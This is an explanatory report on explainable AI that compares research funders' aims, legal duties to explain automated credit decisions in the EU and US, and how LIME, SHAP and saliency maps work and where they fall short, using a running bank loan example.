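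Most of the remaining directions in 2026 are applications, such as designing stellarators (a type of fusion reactor), calculations in quantum physics, and enzymes and other biological parts that survive extreme heat or acid. The only direction that mentions explainability is on scientific imaging, from computer chips to deep space. Many directions fit the "general" half of the title better. According to a note to the English version of the 2023 guide, NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023), the Chinese word for "general" in the title also appears in the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence.

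NSFC's 2026 measures of success are unusually concrete. A model for reading tissue samples must have at least 30 billion parameters and be validated in at least 100 medical institutions. A model that simulates the physical world on video must run for at least 180 seconds and break key physical constraints, such as conservation of energy, at most 5 per cent of the time. The aircraft engine project must produce at least three working prototypes. NSFC set no target for whether a doctor or an engineer understands why a model gave a particular output.

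Perhaps nobody will explain the outputs of deep networks well until someone knows why deep learning works. That would justify the programme's first core problem, but it wouldn't explain why the programme includes aircraft engines. Even if the theory succeeds, the 2026 targets won't measure whether it made any output easier to explain.

### CLARA: explanation as proof

In February 2026, DARPA opened the CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering). The programme's web page, DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), describes its aim as tightly integrating machine learning with automated reasoning, meaning software that derives conclusions from explicit rules. Each team can receive up to $2 million for 15 months of feasibility work and a nine-month second phase. In an amendment to the call, DARPA (2026) set 22 June 2026 as the expected start.

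In its call for the CLARA programme, DARPA asks for "assurance", which it defines as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs (DARPA, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Verifiability means that software can check an output by proving it, and explainability means that a person can follow the proof. In an earlier call for a related programme, CODORD, DARPA wrote the two terms as "verifiability/explainability". CLARA is separate from AI Forge, another 2026 programme, for which DARPA (2026) cited a White House request for research on interpretability.

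In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a set of slides for applicants, the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), illustrated the idea with Regulation W, which restricts transactions between an American bank and its affiliates. In a 2015 pilot, Grosof and colleagues wrote the regulation as logical rules, so that a program could answer a question about compliance and show its proof. A compliance officer with no training in logic could follow the proof, and an engineer could find an error in a single line.

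According to the slides, the pilot was about a thousand times faster than the mostly manual practice of the time, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. These are Grosof's figures for his own project, and a regulation is a favourable case because lawyers have already written it as rules. The bank's loan model was trained on old records and contains no such rules from which to prove a refusal.

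CLARA is meant to close this gap. According to DARPA, the usual approach in industry is to "tack" reasoning software onto a language model or similar system, which then sends requests to that software. DARPA wants the reasoning inside the learning system, in both training and use. Language models are eligible as one kind of neural network, but only connecting one to an outside reasoner would not serve the programme's purpose.

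This requirement matters for faithfulness. Suppose a neural network refuses a loan, and separate software then proves that the bank's lending policy supports the refusal. The proof may be correct, but it only shows that the bank was entitled to refuse, and the network may have refused because of the applicant's district. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, the proof is a justification, and it would be the rationale only if the policy's rules had produced the refusal.

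Even then, a proof does not explain where its premises come from. Grosof's examples of combining the two kinds of AI include DeepProbLog, an existing system that trains neural networks and probabilistic rules together. In its standard demonstration, a network reads handwritten digits and the rules add them up. The proof shows that 3 and 5 make 8, but not why the network read a scrawl as a 3. Similarly, a loan system could prove that the bank must refuse an applicant because their default risk is 31 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. The applicant would learn almost nothing about why their risk was put at 31 per cent. CLARA's success therefore depends on how far the teams can extend the rules into the steps now left to the network, and nobody has yet done this for large neural networks.

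DARPA's measures are stricter than the Commission's. By the end of the first phase, a system must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing system for the same task, so DARPA allows no loss of accuracy in return for explanations. The explanations must have several levels of detail and use natural deduction, a form of proof that moves in small steps, much like ordinary argument. Grosof also limits their "unfolding expansion" to ten, which presumably means that opening up one step reveals at most ten more. Computing time must not explode as the amount of knowledge grows, as it often does with expressive logics.

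None of these measures requires asking people whether they understood. One potential applicant asked whether logical proofs would be enough to establish strong explainability to humans, or whether teams should plan for the ethics review that experiments on people require. DARPA replied that it did not expect the research teams to need such reviews. Its independent evaluators could still run user studies, but the published metrics don't include any. This is a weakness, because the XAI programme's user studies had shown that the effort of reading an explanation can cancel its benefit, which seems especially likely with a long proof made of small steps.

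However, CLARA puts more emphasis on correcting errors than the XAI programme did. Grosof's slides include fine-grained editing in the definition of strong explainability, so that a person who finds a bad rule in a proof can change it. For the bank, this would be clearly better than an explanation that reveals an error nobody knows how to remove.

### Six meanings and the words that signal them

"Explainable" has at least six meanings in the calls, counting the one in DARPA's first programme. The wording around the term usually shows which one is meant.

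| What the funder wants | Wording that signals it | Example | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for someone who works with the system | end users, task performance, appropriate trust | DARPA's XAI programme | Users make better decisions |
| Reasons for the people a decision affects | "right to an explanation", stakeholders, social acceptance | CHIST-ERA | Each group gets an explanation that works for it |
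| One property of a trustworthy product | "explainable" in a list with robust, accountable and fair | Horizon Europe | The system improves on indicators the team proposed |
| A theory of how models learn | basic principles, generalization error, convergence | NSFC, first core problem | The theory holds for large models |
| Knowledge about nature | physics models, physical meaning, mechanisms of reactions | NSFC, science directions | Experiments confirm what the model suggested |
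| A proof that people can follow | verifiability, logical proofs, natural deduction | CLARA | Every output has a proof, with no more errors than before |

Suppose a team had found a way to turn the bank's several hundred decision trees into truthful and useful refusal letters. The work would have suited CHIST-ERA's call well, and the team could have applied to Horizon Europe with lending as its test case. The work would fit none of NSFC's eleven directions for 2026, and DARPA would probably reject it for CLARA because the explanation comes after the decision. A team that proved under what conditions training on loan records converges would have a good case at NSFC and a weak one almost everywhere else.

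The funders differ more in what they mean by explainable AI than in the techniques they support. The Commission, NSFC and DARPA all invite work that combines machine learning with rules, so one team could propose much the same loan model to all three. The Commission's evaluators would ask whether the model's explanations mean something to the user, NSFC's would ask whether it stays accurate with little labelled data, and DARPA's would ask whether it can give a proof for each loan it refuses.

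## What do laws and regulators require to be explained?

A bank that refuses a loan based on a model's output may have to give information to the applicant, its own staff, a supervisory authority and the public. Legislators and regulators have created four separate duties, although people often call all of them "explanation" or "transparency". A document that fulfils one duty can be useless for another.

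| Duty | Who receives the information | Main texts | What they would receive in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for a decision | The refused applicant | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22; AI Act, Article 86; US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A short letter about this refusal |
| Explain how to use a system | The bank that uses it | AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for use |
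| Show that a model is sound | The supervisor | Rules on model risk; AI Act documentation | Test results, design records and, if necessary, access to the model |
| Disclose facts about a model in general | The public and other developers | AI Act, Article 53 and public register | A register entry or a summary of training data |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law, and the AI Act is its 2024 law on AI systems. The AI Act divides duties between *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, who use it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both a provider and a deployer. None of the texts requires the bank to tell an applicant how the several hundred decision trees in its model produced a score.

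### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can state their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

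Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it applies if the bank's software rejects an online application and nobody looks at it, but not if a loan officer studies the file and really could overrule the model. Many cases fall between these. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts. The case was about scores from an outside agency, but it suggests that a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign whatever its own model recommends.

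The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed how much the bank must then explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The firm refused, citing trade secrets, and lost in court in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the firm had already told CK enough.

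The firm had told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing. The explanation therefore described a calculation that could hardly have led to the refusal.

CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert said the firm should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

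The CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation but did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because few people could understand it. A company must explain even a complex system, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

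A file containing all the decision trees would therefore be a bad answer to the loan applicant, even if the bank were willing to send it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's debts had been 9,000 instead of 14,000. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it can be true of the model without describing anything inside it. But if the model also used the applicant's district, the applicant would not learn this from a letter that mentioned only debts, so the bank should probably list the data as well.

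The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful to the system. In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, the applicant is entitled to the rationale, rather than a justification that the system never used. Applying this to CK's case, the Court said that the firm had to explain the real profiling if it differed from the "equal weighting" version.

CK has less power to check that an explanation is faithful. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case balancing. The bank therefore can't refuse to explain just because its model is secret, but the applicant may have to rely on an authority's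 assurance that the explanation matches the model.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it also applies when a loan officer uses that output to make the final decision. High-risk systems include those listed in the Act's Annex III, such as systems that assess people's creditworthiness and some used in employment and education. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in such a decision and of the decision's "main elements" if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

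Neither of these is an explanation of the model. The bank could write that its model estimated a 31 per cent risk of default, that an officer reviewed the file and agreed, and that high debts and three late payments decided the matter. The applicant would learn what part the model played, which the bank might not have had to disclose under the GDPR because an officer was involved, but not necessarily why the model put the risk at 31 per cent. It is debatable whether "main elements of the decision" includes the main reasons for the score, but they seem hard to leave out when the decision follows the score closely.

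Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and for ordinary consumer loans another law may well do so. Under Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including its logic. The assessment doesn't have to be solely automated. An applicant for a personal loan may therefore get more from consumer credit law than from the AI Act, whose right to explanation will matter more in areas such as recruitment.

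### Specific reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The duty is the same whether a person, a points score or a neural network made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant did not meet a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards.

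The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find its connection to creditworthiness puzzling. If a model lowered the applicant's score mainly for living in a certain district, the lender would break this rule by citing high debts instead. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the result. In that respect, American law requires less than the GDPR as interpreted by the CJEU.

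The commentary even describes how to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented case with two factors:

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
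|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| Late payments | 12 | 25 | 30 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant falls short by 20 points on debts and 13 on late payments, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 12 and 18, so late payments are the main reason. The law allows either method, so even with a model this simple, the bank has some choice about which true reason to list first in the letter.

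The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. This guidance is harder to apply to the bank's decision trees because they assign no fixed points to a factor that could be compared directly. The bank needs a post hoc method to estimate each factor's contribution, and the letter will be accurate only if that estimate is accurate.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a law firm's summary, this covers models so opaque that even the lender cannot identify the reasons. The circular deals with the weakness of explainable AI methods more directly than most official documents do. In a footnote,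 the bureau warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

The following year, the bureau addressed the sample forms that many lenders copy. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) says that a lender using AI may tick reasons on the form's checklist only if they specifically and accurately reflect the decision. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

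In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, lists the 2022 circular among them. The 2023 circular may also have been withdrawn, though the legal effect would be small. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025), from the trade association America's Credit Unions, points out that the withdrawn documents were guidance and never had the weight of law. The bureau's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives its new policy of avoiding guidance as the reason and doesn't dispute the documents' content.

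The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, but the bureau is now less likely to check. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a law firm's list last updated in April 2026, reports that the bureau had also dismissed most of its enforcement actions. Applicants can sue under the Act themselves, but someone who receives a plausible letter about high debts has no obvious reason to suspect that they were actually refused because of the district.

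### Instructions for the people who use a system

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

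Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a software company. Useful instructions would tell the loan officer that among applicants with a score of 31, about 31 in 100 defaulted. They might add that the company tested the model on salaried employees, that it makes more mistakes with self-employed people, and that nobody should use it for business loans. These instructions would answer two of the questions on DARPA's 2016 list, when the system succeeds and when it fails, without giving the reasons for any single output.

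Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A company whose product includes an explanation tool must therefore describe it. This wording is hard to read as requiring every company to build one, although a company might need something similar to meet the general requirement if officers could not otherwise interpret the scores.

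The instructions also affect what the applicant can learn. Article 86 requires the bank, not the software company, to answer the applicant. If the company told the bank only how to read the score, the bank will struggle to explain the reasons for it.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, after delays in preparing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and most of the duties for them. These sections will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 13 is in the second of the postponed sections, so providers of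 loan models do not have to comply with it yet.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in Chapter IX, which the legislators did not postpone, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), which the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) published before the amendments, gives the same date for the right to explanation. Read on its own, Article 86 has been in force since August.

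But the right only covers decisions based on a *high-risk* system, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because it exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before that date, unless someone significantly changes the system's design afterwards. The exemption covers all of "this Regulation" except the Act's prohibitions, and therefore includes Article 86. Every loan model now in use predates December 2027, so on this reading, applicants have no enforceable right under Article 86 today, whichever chapter it is in.

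The exemption could also last. A private bank that starts using its model in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design would never owe explanations under the AI Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) likewise concludes that older systems generally escape the high-risk obligations until such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no final deadline. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes the exemption as a structural gap in the law. Banks retrain their models regularly, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether fitting the same kind of decision trees to newer loan records counts as a significant change in design.

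The GDPR has no such exemption for older systems. For at least the next year, Europeans' right to an explanation of a fully automated refusal comes from the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

### Evidence for a supervisor

A financial supervisor wants to know whether a bank's model is sound. Loan refusal letters, however many there are, can't show whether the model's estimates hold up in a recession. American supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk asked banks for three kinds of evidence: that a model's design made sense, that it continued to work as intended, and that its predictions matched what later happened. Only the first really requires someone to understand how the model works. For example, a bank can compare predicted with actual defaults without that understanding.

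Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They observed that existing rules on model risk seldom mention explainability but often presuppose it. A bank can't easily document a model's logic, or have independent staff challenge its assumptions, if nobody understands the model. Enforcing such rules strictly might keep banks from using complex models even when those models predict better.

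They proposed letting supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance, provided that the bank assesses and manages the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggested restricting complex AI to certain kinds of loans or setting an output floor. The floor limits the damage if the model is wrong for reasons that nobody understands. If a standard formula gives a capital requirement of 100 million and the floor is 70 per cent, the bank must hold at least 70 million, however low the model's own figure is.

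This is a sensible way to protect depositors, because a supervisor can control the size of a loss without knowing its cause. But it doesn't protect applicants, because a model can predict total defaults very accurately while treating people from one district unfairly, and a capital floor won't reveal that. To detect the unfairness, the supervisor would have to compare refusals and defaults across groups, which it can also do mostly from the model's inputs and outputs.

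Supervisors can obtain more detail about a system if they need it. The AI Act requires technical documentation to describe a high-risk system's general logic and main design choices, and the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the information it needs for its work. The 2026 amendments also allow the European Commission's AI Office to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". That power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those on very large online platforms. The national financial supervisor oversees the bank's loan model instead. None of these texts specifies a method of explanation or how much detail should satisfy a supervisor.

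### What the standards add

Standards bodies have tried to define what makes an explanation good, which most of the legal texts leave vague. Phillips and colleagues (2021) set out NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
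- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could meet it with a false or unintelligible explanation. The second and third set that standard, but they can conflict. For example, a full printout of the bank's decision trees would be accurate but meaningless to the applicant. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, since a bank can truthfully explain why its model made a mistake.

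The legal texts differ in how far they reflect these principles. The CJEU's reading of the GDPR requires explanations to be both meaningful and accurate. Regulation B has strong requirements for accuracy but weaker ones for understandability. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations without expressly requiring accurate ones, although a court would be unlikely to accept a false one. Knowledge limits are mostly covered by the instructions required under Article 13.

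The four principles are not legally binding, and NIST's broader 2023 framework for managing AI risks has partly superseded them. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and advises organisations to explain, validate and document their models, but it doesn't set a minimum standard either. The 2025 ISO/IEC specification supplements the framework with a vocabulary and a catalogue of methods. Following all three documents would not guarantee that a bank's letters comply with Regulation B.

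### Facts about a model in general

Some transparency duties do not concern a particular decision or user. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content used for training and keep technical documentation. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

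If the bank uses a language model to write its refusal letters, the applicant could look up that summary and might find that the developer trained the model on websites and licensed books. This could interest an author whose book was included, but the applicant would not learn from it why the loan was refused, or whether the reasons in the letter, however fluent, are the loan model's real ones.

The AI Act also provides for a public register of high-risk systems, in which providers must briefly describe the information their system uses and its operating logic. For the loan model, "estimates the risk of default from income, debts and payment history using decision trees" might be enough. The GDPR similarly requires a company that makes fully automated decisions to tell people so when it collects their data, and to give them meaningful information about the logic. A bank can write this notice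 before any application arrives, so the notice can't include the reasons for a particular refusal.

### How far does the right to explanation reach?

In 2019, CHIST-ERA wrote that a right to an explanation seemed likely. By then, lawyers had been arguing for three years about whether the GDPR already contained one. Goodman and Flaxman had claimed in 2016 that the GDPR would create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that Goodman and Flaxman had misread the regulation.

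They had good textual arguments. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The European Parliament had wanted the article itself to require an explanation, but the final text left this out. Article 15(1)(h) also uses the same phrase, "the logic involved", as the duty to inform people when collecting their data. No decision exists at that stage, so the phrase could only mean a general description of how the system works. On this view, the loan applicant could learn that the bank uses income and debts to estimate risk, but not why it refused them.

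Selbst and Powles answered in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights. An applicant who doesn't know why a bank refused them can't effectively contest the refusal.

The CJEU took a position close to Selbst and Powles's. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, and held that the article gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. There is therefore no longer serious dispute that the right exists for fully automated decisions, though people still disagree about how much explanation it requires, particularly under the AI Act.

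BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, takes the broadest view. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) follows the CJEU in defining the right by its purpose. BEUC argues that because people can complain to an authority about violations of the AI Act, an explanation under Article 86 must enable them to recognise a violation. For instance, it could reveal that the system used biased data, hadn't been properly validated, or had ineffective human oversight. BEUC also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request.

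The argument from purpose has some force, because the legislators used the same word, "meaningful", in both laws. But Article 86 names the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, and reading it to cover the quality of the training data is a considerable stretch. People can also complain to an authority without first receiving an explanation. In practice, one refusal rarely reveals bias, so the check BEUC expects a letter to one person to provide is a supervisor's job.

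An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, is much less optimistic about Article 86. It argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only certain high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides an equivalent. BEUC concedes in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does. The SCHUFA judgment leaves fewer decisions for Article 86, because a decision can count as automated under the GDPR when people merely follow a score.

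The narrower view of Article 86 looks right for the bank's applicant, who loses little by it as long as the GDPR or consumer credit law entitles them to the reasons. The dispute matters more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who has read an AI system's ranking, because the recruiter's real involvement may put the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Official guidance could narrow the disagreement. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, and that a final version might be ready by the end of the year. The GDPR may also change, as the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including to Article 22. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security consultancy usd expects agreement on the remaining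 proposals in the first half of 2027.

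## How do the standard explanation methods work, and are they faithful to the model?

To give an applicant the reasons for a refusal, the bank has to use a post hoc method to estimate them from its several hundred decision trees. Developers mostly use LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations. The first three are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to the output.

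Suppose the bank's model gives each application a credit score out of 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 60. The applicant with a low income and high debts scores 56.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. It is what DARPA called model induction, applied to a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a procedure that would work like this for the loan:

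1. Create several thousand artificial applicants by randomly altering the real applicant's income, debts and other details.
2. Run the bank's model on each of them and record the scores.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the scores, so that the closest artificial applicants count most.

The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. For the third step, Ribeiro and colleagues used the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With σ at 1, an artificial applicant half a unit away gets a weight of 0.78, and one two units away gets 0.02. Raising σ to 2 increases the distant applicant's weight to 0.37. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took less than three seconds on a laptop.

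LIME can reveal serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on posts it had not seen. For one post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The test posts had the same peculiarity, so the classifier could rely on these words and still score well.

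One weakness of LIME is that its coefficients depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose the applicant's score drops by 14 points as soon as debts exceed 9,000, and is flat on either side. The applicant owes 14,000. In a narrow neighbourhood of 12,000 to 16,000, debts make no difference, so LIME gives them a coefficient of about zero. In a wide one, LIME fits a sloping line, which implies that each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by a few points. Both results describe the model's behaviour over some range, but neither shows the applicant that the threshold is at 9,000. The coefficients can also change from one run to the next because LIME samples at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook such uncertainty.

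Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the fitted sum matches the model on the artificial cases and showing the user the result. A bank that did this would at least know when not to rely on LIME.

### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and a reference score.

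Take as the reference an applicant with a high income and low debts, and suppose the two differ in nothing else. The model gives these scores:

| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 80 |
| Low | Low | 70 |
| High | High | 74 |
| Low | High | 56 |

Low income alone lowers the score by 10 and high debts alone lower it by 6, but together they lower it by 24. The extra 8 points come from the combination, so it isn't obvious which feature they should be attributed to.

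Shapley's rule changes the features one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect across the orders. If income changes first, the model's output falls by 10 points, and changing debts then lowers it by another 14. If debts change first, the output falls by 6, and changing income then lowers it by another 18. The attribution to income is therefore the average of 10 and 18, which is 14, and the attribution to debts is the average of 14 and 6, which is 10. Each attribution equals the feature's effect when changed alone plus half of the extra 8 points lost when both change.

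For any number of features, the formula is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, and S is a set of features that already have the applicant's values. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when feature i also takes the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is one half in both cases, which gives the averages above.

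Lundberg and Lee argued for this rule by claiming that no other method that adds up one number per feature has all three of these properties: (1) the attributions sum exactly to the difference being explained, (2) a missing feature gets zero, and (3) a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes no less than before in every combination. LIME's usual settings violate the first property, the third, or both.

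The proof is sound, but it takes for granted a decision about what a missing feature is. The bank's model can't score an application without an income, so SHAP fills the gap with values from reference applicants. The answer depends on who they are:

| Reference | Reference score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debts | 80 | −14 | −10 | −24 |
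| Low income, low debts | 70 | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| High income, high debts | 74 | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Half the first, half the second | 75 | −7 | −12 | −19 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but income is the main reason in the first row and irrelevant in the second. In practice, developers average over a sample of past applicants, as in the last row. If more than two in nine of those applicants resemble the second reference and the rest resemble the first, debts overtake income as the main reason. All four rows are correct answers to slightly different questions, so an attribution without its reference is incomplete. American credit law similarly lets lenders compare an applicant either with those who just passed or with all applicants.

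Filling in missing values causes another problem when features are related. If SHAP draws each missing value independently, it runs the model on very unlikely applicants, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. SHAP can instead draw only values that fit what is already known about the applicant. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores. For example, a model that doesn't use the applicant's district could appear to use it because the district helps to predict debts.

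The exact calculation also takes too much computation when there are many features, because thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The simplest shortcut is for a weighted sum with independent features, though few people would need SHAP for such a model. The attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. If every thousand of debt lowers the score by 2 points and the applicant owes 5,000 more than average, the attribution is −10.

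### Saliency maps

For neural networks that classify images, developers often use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. A saliency map shows the largest values as bright spots. Gradients don't help explain the bank's decision trees, because the trees' scores move in steps and a tiny change in income usually leaves the score unchanged.

Researchers have developed many variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, so its result depends on the baseline, much as SHAP's depends on a reference. GradCAM uses the network's last layer of image features instead of individual pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, which makes the maps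 look sharper.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convincing-looking maps, such as one that sharply outlines the bird in a photo, depend on what the network has learned. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no trained weights were left, and compared the maps before and after. The second compared a properly trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them.

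Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, since their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed, so a developer would have seen almost the same picture for a trained network and a useless one. The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. The bird's outline remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps.

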